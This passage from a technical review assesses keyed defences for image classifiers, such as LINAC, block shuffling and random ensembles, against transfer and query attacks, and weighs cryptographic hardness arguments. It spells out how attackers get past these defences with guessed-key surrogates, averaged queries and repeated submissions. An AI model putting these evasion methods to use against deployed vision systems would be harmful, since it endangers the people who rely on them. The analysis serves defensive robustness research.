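| Reconstruction-based | 10 | 51.17 | 71.89 |
| All sources | 23 | 37.04 | 68.41 |

The reconstruction-based networks are modified LINAC classifiers with the attacker's own keys. They receive the reproduced colours instead of the inner activations, which makes them vulnerable to BPDA. L-infinity attacks computed on any one of them reduced the real system's accuracy to between 62% and 65%, compared with 82% for attacks computed on an ordinary network or on a faithful copy of LINAC with the wrong key. One likely reason is that the modified version still drops fine detail, so an attack on it has to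 use changes coarse enough to survive the fitting, and those changes survive the real encoding too.

Adversarially trained networks were the best single source models for transfer attacks, even though they were developed independently of LINAC. They don't respond to small, arbitrary patterns, so an attack that fools one has to alter the features that many classifiers rely on. An attack on an ordinary network can exploit quirks that other networks may not share.

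Pooling several source networks helps the attacker because only one altered version of each image has to succeed, and 23 networks with four attacks give 92 versions. Together, the ten reconstruction-based networks reduced accuracy to 51.17%, at least 11 points lower than any one of them did alone. If their successes had been independent, almost no image would have survived all ten. The same images therefore tend to be vulnerable each time, and each new network of the same kind adds less.

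Rusu and colleagues write that pooled attacks are much stronger than those from any single source. This is true of most sources, but the network trained for L2 robustness reached 39.20% alone, and adding the other 22 lowered that figure by only about two points.

Part of the apparent gain for AutoAttack comes from how accuracy is counted. AutoAttack on one of the attacker's LINAC copies left an accuracy of 93.21%, which is higher than the clean accuracy, so the figure must include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack and right after it. These chance corrections disappear when an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under the attacks from all ten copies, and the accuracy measured that way was 84.00%.

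An attacker who can't see the system's answers can't tell which of his 92 versions works. If he has one attempt per image, the relevant result is that of the best single attack from a single source. This was PGD on the network trained for L2, which left 44.06% accuracy in L-infinity and 74.19% in L2.

Hiding the weights would gain LINAC roughly two points of accuracy in L-infinity and seven in L2, since PBA, which needs the weights, lowered its accuracy by about that much more than the pooled transfer attacks did. Rusu and colleagues did use the weights to pick the ten keys for their surrogates, but this made no visible difference. Secrecy would matter far more for their block-shuffling classifier, which PBA defeated completely and the transfer attacks did not.

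### Transfer attacks on shuffled images

In their October 2020 paper, AprilPyone and Kiya tested a transfer attack in which the attacker trains a substitute with the published algorithm and a guessed key, then attacks the substitute. The attack succeeded on 5.07% of images for pixel shuffling, 1.49% for bit flipping and 6.41% for FFX encryption. Substitutes of this kind were also the least effective source in the LINAC tests, and these results are weak evidence of how the methods would hold up against attacks transferred from an adversarially trained network. Even attacks transferred from an ordinary network did far more damage to Rusu and colleagues' shuffling classifier, reducing its accuracy from 97% to 60.65%.

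A guessed key can still be dangerous if the defender cuts down on training. In their ImageNet paper, MaungMaung and colleagues trained some of their keyed vision transformers with LoRA, which freezes the weights of an existing model and adds a few small matrices to it. The defender then adjusts only 1.4 million numbers instead of 86.6 million. The next table compares LoRA with full training, with accuracy in percent and a budget of 4/255.

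| Training | Block size | No attack | Attack computed on the public model | Attack computed on a copy with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 83.40 | 78.76 | 81.45 |
| Full | 16 | 82.02 | 78.69 | 79.58 |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.12 | 78.44 | 51.56 |
| LoRA | 8 | 79.94 | 78.69 | 7.62 |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.71 | 78.96 | 0.73 |

At a block size of 16, an attacker without the defender's key or finished weights defeated the defence almost completely, using only the public model that the defender had started from, the training data and a key of his own. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA's changes to the first layer fail to capture the shuffle. In that case, the models may have learned to rely on properties that no shuffle alters, such as the average brightness of a block, and two models with different keys would share the same weaknesses. The attack computed on the public model did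 not reveal this vulnerability, so a tester who used only that attack would have passed all three LoRA models.

The group's patch-embedding paper contains a similar warning about an older model. MaungMaung and colleagues list results for a 50-layer network with shuffled 4 by 4 blocks, tested under its original threat model, in which the attacker has the weights. Its accuracy was 75.69% on clean images and 66.95% under an attack computed on the public model, but only 10.06% when the attacker used a guessed key. The later ImageNet paper repeats the first two figures and omits the third.

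### Asking the defended system

AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never sees the system's predictions under the correct key, as do Rusu and colleagues. The attacker can't compute them himself, but a public service transforms every uploaded image with the correct key and returns the prediction.

Secret weights don't help here either. From outside, the transformation and the classifier form a single function from images to scores, and the attacker only has to find an input that this function misclassifies.

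Score-based attacks use the probabilities that a service returns. SPSA estimates the gradient from them. It adds a small random pattern v of plus and minus ones to the image, subtracts the same pattern from a second copy, and compares the two losses. Averaged over n patterns, this gives

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+cv_i) - L(x-cv_i)}{2c}\, v_i$$

where c is the size of the change and L(x) is now the loss of the whole system on the image x. The attacker then takes steps along the estimate, much as in PGD. Square needs no estimate. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square by the full budget, keeps the change if the correct class loses probability, and tries another square.

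Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. The attacker starts from a picture that the system assigns to another class and moves it towards the picture he wants to disguise, stopping just before the label changes to the original picture's class. He then takes small random steps along the boundary between the classes and keeps those that bring the altered picture closer to the original.

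In their November 2020 tests, AprilPyone and Kiya let the attacker query correctly keyed models. These tests also included the Square attack and a comparison with adversarial training. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rates in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last two rows describe ensembles, which AprilPyone and Kiya proposed as a remedy.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | SPSA | NATTACK | Square |
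|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.45 | 100.00 | 99.64 | 99.19 |
| Full pixel shuffle | 65.16 | 99.70 | 99.40 | 98.80 |
| Block shuffle, size 4 | 91.84 | 99.71 | 99.90 | 98.86 |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.80 | 33.47 | 40.06 | 33.50 |
| Nine keyed models, all with block size 2 | 95.38 | 58.33 | 9.21 | 11.32 |
| Nine keyed models, visible one with block size 16 | 95.56 | 8.90 | 1.73 | 0.82 |

The keyed models did no better than the undefended one. Square needed at most 2,000 queries per image, while the settings for NATTACK allow about 30,000. Adversarial training did far better than the keyed defences when the attacker could see the model's answers to queries, although it had looked much worse when he could not.

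Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, found the same with a larger model. A vision transformer trained on shuffled 16 by 16 blocks classified 97.69% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy stayed at or above 93.78% under gradient attacks made without the key, but fell to 0.43% under the query attack Square. The same transformer without a key scored 0.85% under Square.

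Neither paper includes a decision-based attack. There is no obvious reason why a fixed key would stop one, since the same image always gets the same label. Rusu and colleagues didn't query LINAC under its true key, so its resistance to such attacks is unknown. LINAC is also deterministic, but the detail lost in fitting could slow an attack that works with small changes.

An attacker can also use the service's answers in a transfer attack. Hu and colleagues note that the attacker can label a collection of images with these answers and train a surrogate to imitate them. Such a surrogate copies the system's mistakes as well as its correct labels, which PBA's substitute for LINAC failed to do.

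### Several keyed models at once

AprilPyone and Kiya's remedy uses nine models with different keys. Users see the class probabilities from only one of them, the front-end model, while a majority vote of all nine decides the label. An attacker who follows the probabilities is therefore attacking only the front-end model, and his query attack becomes a transfer attack on the other eight. The defence works best when the front-end model differs from the rest. With a block size of 16 for the front end and 2 for the others, SPSA's success rate was 8.90%, compared with 58.33% when all nine used blocks of 2.

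The exact rates are uncertain because AprilPyone and Kiya say they tested 1,000 images, but rates such as 58.33% are impossible with exactly 1,000. The large differences in the table are still convincing.

The more serious problem is that the system has to reveal the final label to be useful, and a decision-based attack needs only that label. It would follow the vote and ignore the front-end model's probabilities. Those probabilities would also often mislead honest users. The earlier shuffling model with a block size of 16 had an accuracy of 76.22%. If the front-end model is about as accurate, its probabilities would favour the wrong class for roughly one in five images that the vote gets right.

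Iijima and colleagues use randomness instead. They train four transformers with different keys, and for each query the system averages the outputs of three or four of them, chosen at random. Two nearly identical images can then get different scores just because the system chose different transformers, so the attacker can't easily tell whether the last change helped. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. The attacker runs APGD, an improved version of PGD, without the keys.

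| Model | Clean | APGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.03 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| One keyed transformer | 97.69 | 93.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Average of four keyed transformers | 98.27 | 98.24 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Random choice from four | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 | 76.29 |

The third row shows that extra keys alone do not help against query attacks. Almost all the improvement comes from the random choice, and adding a fifth transformer improved the result further.

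The 76% would probably not hold against an attacker who expected the randomness. Square does not correct for random variation in the scores, but the attacker could send the same image several times and average the scores, as EOT averages gradients. With four transformers, there are only five possible combinations (four sets of three, and all four), so repeated queries with the same image would return at most five different answers. Sending each image ten times would remove most of the noise but require ten times as many queries. The attacker could also submit a borderline image repeatedly until the system drew a combination that misclassified it, as Lucas and colleagues showed for other random defences.

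An earlier paper from the same group, *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples* (2023), tested the effect of leaked keys. APGD failed when the attacker knew at most one of the four keys. When the attacker knew all four, the random ensemble was about as vulnerable to APGD as the plain average. Using several keys therefore gives the defender some time to react if one leaks.

Training four complete transformers takes a lot of computation, so for ImageNet, MaungMaung and colleagues share most of the network between keys. They leave the main body of a public model unchanged. For each of five keys, they retrain only the final classifying layer and the first layer, the patch embedding, which turns each 7 by 7 block into a list of features. The system picks one key at random for every query. The attacker knows the main body but not the keys or the retrained layers, so this defence hides learned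 weights as well.

Clean accuracy fell to 71.55%, from 80.15% for the public model. Attacks computed on the public model at 4/255 reduced it to 64.74%, and attacks with a guessed key reduced it to 70.05%. In a stronger test, the attacker trained his own set of secret layers and averaged gradients over them. The L-infinity success rate was 8.46% with one key, 10.93% with three and 14.77% with five. The rate was still rising at five keys, and an attacker could train more.

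MaungMaung and colleagues describe their defence as part of an online service whose users may be hostile, but they compute every attack on the attacker's own models, which leaves out query attacks, the main threat to such a service. As a precaution for their own defence, Hu and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several denoisers with different keys, but they leave testing this to future work.

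Kiya is an author of all these papers on ensembles, and the figures come from the defences' own designers. Keyed defences have generally done worse when outsiders tested them, as when Rusu and colleagues tested block shuffling and Hu and colleagues tested the sign-reversing ensemble. Iijima and colleagues also report higher accuracy than the leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, but those entries face an attacker who knows everything about them. MaungMaung and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair.

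### Storing the key

Every classification uses the key, so it has to be available wherever the system transforms images. If the provider stores it, anyone who can submit an image gets classifications made with the correct key. AprilPyone and Kiya describe an alternative in which users supply the key. This excludes people who don't have it, but every user then does, and a dishonest one can run query attacks or pass the key on. That arrangement suits a service with a few trusted clients better than one open to the public.

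In a product such as a car, the key has to ship with the model. Hu and colleagues argue that a car has no time to consult a distant server, so its classifier must sit in local memory, where an attacker can read it. They expect a short key to be easier to protect than the weights of a large network. That seems right if the key is stored in a separate secure chip, but an attacker who can copy the weights can also copy a key stored in the same memory.

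The model's design can also reveal the key. Hu and colleagues deliberately avoid training the denoiser to unshuffle the pixels. If it learned to do so, an attacker with its weights could feed it an image with a single bright column and read the shuffle from the output.

### Replacing the key

LINAC and the original block-wise methods require the defender to retrain the whole classifier for a new key, but some keyed defences require less training. Hu and colleagues' classifier never receives a shuffled image, so a new key requires only a new denoiser. Secret feature selection requires even less training. Barni and colleagues trained each new final classifier on 20,000 image patches per class, compared with 100,000 or 500,000 for the original networks.

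MaungMaung and colleagues propose giving every device its own key, so that breaking one device doesn't expose the others. Full training on ImageNet took about 900 minutes on four A100 graphics cards, or 60 card-hours per key. Fine-tuning with LoRA took about 1,200 minutes on one card, or 20 card-hours. With full training, separate keys for 10,000 cars would take 600,000 card-hours, so a manufacturer would probably share each key among many cars.

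A replacement also has to reach the devices. If each weight takes four bytes, a fully retrained transformer is a download of about 350 megabytes, while the LoRA changes come to less than six. But an attack with a guessed key defeated the LoRA models, so for now a manufacturer would have to send the larger file. Any car that missed the update would keep using the leaked key.

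## Whether robustness can rest on computational hardness

Keyed defences borrow ideas from cryptography, but their designers support their claims by running known attacks and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. Cryptographers usually want a proof that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

### What a cryptographic guarantee is

In a digital signature scheme, for example, a signer holds a private signing key and publishes a matching verification key. She uses the signing key to compute a short string, the signature, for each message, and anyone can check the signature with the verification key.

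A cryptographic guarantee defines a break as winning a game. In the game for digital signatures, the attacker sees the verification key, asks for signatures on messages of his choice, and wins if he produces a valid signature on any other message. The scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time grows at most polynomially with the key length n has a negligible chance of winning. A chance is negligible if, for every constant c, it stays below 1/n^c once n is large enough.

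The proof is a reduction, which turns any successful attacker into a program that solves a problem researchers believe is hard, such as reversing a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to undo). If no fast program can solve that problem, no fast attacker can succeed by any method. The guarantee is conditional because nobody has proved that these problems are hard.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define a similar game for classifiers:

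1. A challenger trains a classifier on random examples.
2. The challenger draws a new example x with label y and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker runs the classifier on any inputs he likes, draws more examples if he wants them, and submits an altered input x′.
4. He wins if x′ is within the perturbation budget and the classifier gives it a wrong label without flagging it as tampered.

Step 3 gives the attacker the classifier's answers, so pixel shuffling loses this game to query attacks.

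### Why a large key space proves nothing

A large number of possible keys protects only against an attacker who guesses keys. Basing robustness on computational hardness would require a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who can find adversarial examples can also solve a hard problem, such as recovering the key. If PBA's reported results are correct, no such reduction can exist for recovering the exact order of a pixel shuffle, because PBA defeated the shuffle without finding the order.

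An attacker can succeed with much less than the key, because he needs only a rough direction in which a small change to the input alters the label. By the earlier estimate for bit flipping, getting 60% of the gradient's signs right still raises the loss by about a fifth as much as getting them all right. With a good cipher, by contrast, having 60% of the key's bits would not let him read any of the message.

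The classifier also has to work, which limits how much the transformation can hide. Suppose the defender encrypted whole images with a secure modern cipher. By the usual definition of security, no fast program without the key could tell encrypted cats from encrypted dogs, even after seeing many labelled examples of each. Neural network training is such a program, so a network trained on the encrypted images would do no better than guessing on new ones. If a keyed classifier reaches 90% accuracy, its transformation is therefore not a secure cipher. FFX encryption avoids this problem by encrypting pixel values one at a time and leaving half of them unchanged. The defender therefore can't rely on the cipher's own guarantee, though this doesn't prove that adversarial examples are easy to find.

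Taran and colleagues say the key should contain as much randomness as the image. This resembles the condition for a one-time pad, a cipher that even unlimited computing power cannot break, except that a keyed classifier applies the same key to every image instead of using each key only once.

### A learning problem protected by signatures

Garg and colleagues found a learning problem with a real reduction. They start from any classification problem and any classifier h for it that makes few ordinary errors but is vulnerable to small changes in its input. Inputs are bit strings, and the budget limits how many bits the attacker may change.

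Their first idea is to attach a signature to every input. The new classifier checks the signature and applies h if it is valid. Otherwise, it outputs a star to signal tampering. An attacker who changes the input needs a new signature, which he can't compute without the signing key.

This version has two flaws. First, the learner would need the verification key, although a learning problem is supposed to provide only examples. Second, nobody without the signing key could generate new examples. Garg and colleagues therefore draw a fresh pair of keys for every example and include the verification key in the input.

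That opens a new line of attack, because the attacker could replace the verification key with one of his own and sign whatever he liked. To stop him, they store the key in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy that a decoder recovers the original even after someone has changed a fixed share of the bits. An input now consists of the data x, the signature σ and the encoded key c, and the classifier computes

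$$h'(x,\sigma,c)=\begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } x \text{ under } \mathrm{Decode}(c)\\ \star & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the encoded key has 10,000 bits, the code can correct 1,000 errors, the signature has 300 bits, and changing five bits of x is enough to fool h. An attacker with unlimited computing power can change those five bits and try every possible signature until he finds a valid one, so he succeeds with at most 305 changes. An attacker with realistic computing power fails even with 1,000 changes, because he can't change the key that the decoder recovers and would have to forge a signature to get an altered x past the check.

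The reduction uses the same reasoning to turn a successful attack on the classifier into a forged signature. A would-be forger receives a verification key, picks an example x, requests its signature and assembles the complete input. He gives this input to the classifier's attacker. If the attack succeeds, the altered data and its signature are the forgery. By the theorem, a polynomial-time attacker can raise the error rate above h's ordinary rate by only a negligible amount. The result requires very short signatures, which cryptographers can build if exponentially hard one-way functions exist, a stronger assumption than ordinary signatures require.

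The attacker can see the classifier's weights, its algorithm and the verification key, but only the person who created the example ever had the signing key. Taran and colleagues argued that no algorithm can be secure unless it contains something unknown to the attacker. Here the secret is the signing key, which is outside the classifier, so nobody can extract it from the weights as PBA in effect does.

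Garg and colleagues also give a version for systems that must always output a label, such as a traffic sign classifier. Each input contains many copies of a signature string, and the label is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is not. Changing a 1 to a 0 requires corrupting every copy, which exceeds the attacker's budget, and changing a 0 to a 1 requires forging a signature. The error rate under attack is close to zero if the attacker has limited computing power and 50% if it is unlimited. However, this version can't be applied to an existing classification problem, because its label only records whether the input has a valid signature.

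Their last theorem derives hardness from robustness. If a classifier resists fast attackers noticeably better than unlimited ones, and if examples are easy to generate and distances easy to check, then some problems in NP (those whose solutions are quick to check) must be hard to solve in typical cases. The proof expresses the search for an adversarial example as a logical formula, which usually has a solution that no fast program can find. Such hardness would imply that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question, so a designer who wants to prove that a classifier has this advantage must assume some form of hardness.

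### Photographs arrive unsigned

A manufacturer could build digital signing into a camera, but the signature would not reveal changes made to the scene before the picture was taken, such as a sticker on a road sign. The signature check would also reject images that had been changed harmlessly, for example by being compressed again. The image classifier itself would be as easy to fool as before.

The fresh keys cause another problem in practice. Anyone can generate a key pair, so an attacker could sign an adversarial photograph with his own key and upload it, and the classifier would accept it. This isn't a break under the theorem's definition, because the new input differs from the original in far too many bits, but a deployed system has no original to compare it with. To prevent this, the system would have to accept only trusted keys, and it would then be checking where a picture came from.

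Garg and colleagues leave the question open for image classification. They also describe an earlier negative result by two of the group, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who showed that a fast attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a small share of an input's parts. Their result applies when the parts are statistically independent and the attacker is limited by the number of parts changed. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so the result doesn't settle the question for images.

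### Hardness can help the attacker

A defender also has limited computing power. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar and Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient one does. One of the constructions needs only one-way functions, the minimal assumption in cryptography. The paper also proves that any such task would yield useful cryptographic tools.

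Encryption can hide an attack from efficient defenders. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) describe a task in which each natural input contains a public key, the correct label and an encrypted copy of that label, so a classifier only has to read the unencrypted label. The attacker encrypts one random bit, which becomes the true label, and writes another random bit as the unencrypted label. Without the decryption key, no efficient defender can do better than guessing, or even notice that the input is unusual. The task is artificial, like that of Garg and colleagues, but it shows that adding cryptography to a learning problem doesn't automatically favour the defender.

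### When the defender has more computing power

A related line of theory compares the attacker's resources with the defender's. The attacker may submit any input, not just a slightly altered one, and the defender may flag inputs as suspicious. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that every classification task it covers allows at least one of three things: a defence, an attack that fools all efficient defenders while looking like ordinary data, or a watermark, which is hidden behaviour that lets a model's owner prove ownership. The 2025 paper removes the watermark from the list when one side has roughly the square of the other's computing power.

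The 2024 paper draws a rule of thumb from this. A defender with a computing budget of about T² can build a defence, if one exists, against an attacker with a budget of T. Cryptography favours the defender far more, since the owner of a key does very little work and the attacker would have to do an astronomical amount. Taken literally, and ignoring constant factors, the rule sets the defender's budget at 10^30 operations when the attacker's is 10^15. A chip running at 10^15 operations a second would finish the attacker's work in one second and the defender's in about 32 million years. The T² budget is sufficient, but a particular task may need much less.

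The defender in the 2025 paper publishes a model and a rule for flagging inputs but keeps secret the random values that the rule uses. One of these values is a coin toss that selects between two checks. In the first, a second defender with hidden randomness decides whether to flag the input. The second check flags the input if that defender's output differs from the published model's. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, but in the theorem the attacker chooses his input before he sees any flags, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who learns about the secret by querying the system.

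The theorem's guarantees are also weak. For one choice of settings, either fewer than 54% of the attacker's inputs cause errors, or the rule flags them at a rate that differs from normal by at least 0.1 percentage points. Guessing on this two-class task would give 50% errors. Another choice lowers the error bound to 25%, but then the flagging rates may differ by as little as 0.005 percentage points, which could take hundreds of millions of inputs to detect.

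Gluch and colleagues prove a stronger result for one task with many valid answers, where a defender who does extra computation after receiving the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. LINAC also does much of its computation after an image arrives, but the result does not support it, because in classification the defender could put the extra computation into the published flagging rule, and the advantage disappears.

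### The case for and against hardness-based defences

Rusu and colleagues take the theorem of Garg and colleagues as evidence that making attacks computationally hard, without removing adversarial examples, is sound in principle. They see promise in preventing the attacker from running the defended classifier, an approach that isn't limited to one kind of perturbation. They tested a single LINAC classifier under both norms, whereas adversarial training usually prepares a network for a particular norm and budget.

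A keyed defence could in theory earn trust without a proof, as AES, the standard cipher, has done. Nobody has reduced the security of AES to a simpler hard problem, but people trust it because skilled attackers have spent decades failing to break it. The record of keyed defences so far is poor. Block-wise shuffling was broken within two years, and LINAC has apparently had no outside test. Rusu and colleagues themselves conclude that using cryptographic principles in a design is not enough to prevent efficient attacks.

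The deeper objection is that classifiers and ciphers need opposite properties. A good cipher turns two nearly identical messages into unrelated outputs, whereas a useful image classifier has to give nearly identical photographs the same label, and gradient training depends on small changes having small, predictable effects. PBA and query attacks exploit these regularities. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) points to a related obstacle, that cryptography works on discrete bits while deep learning maps real numbers to real numbers. Garg and colleagues avoid the conflict by keeping the signature check separate from the classifier, but that works only for inputs that someone trustworthy has already signed.
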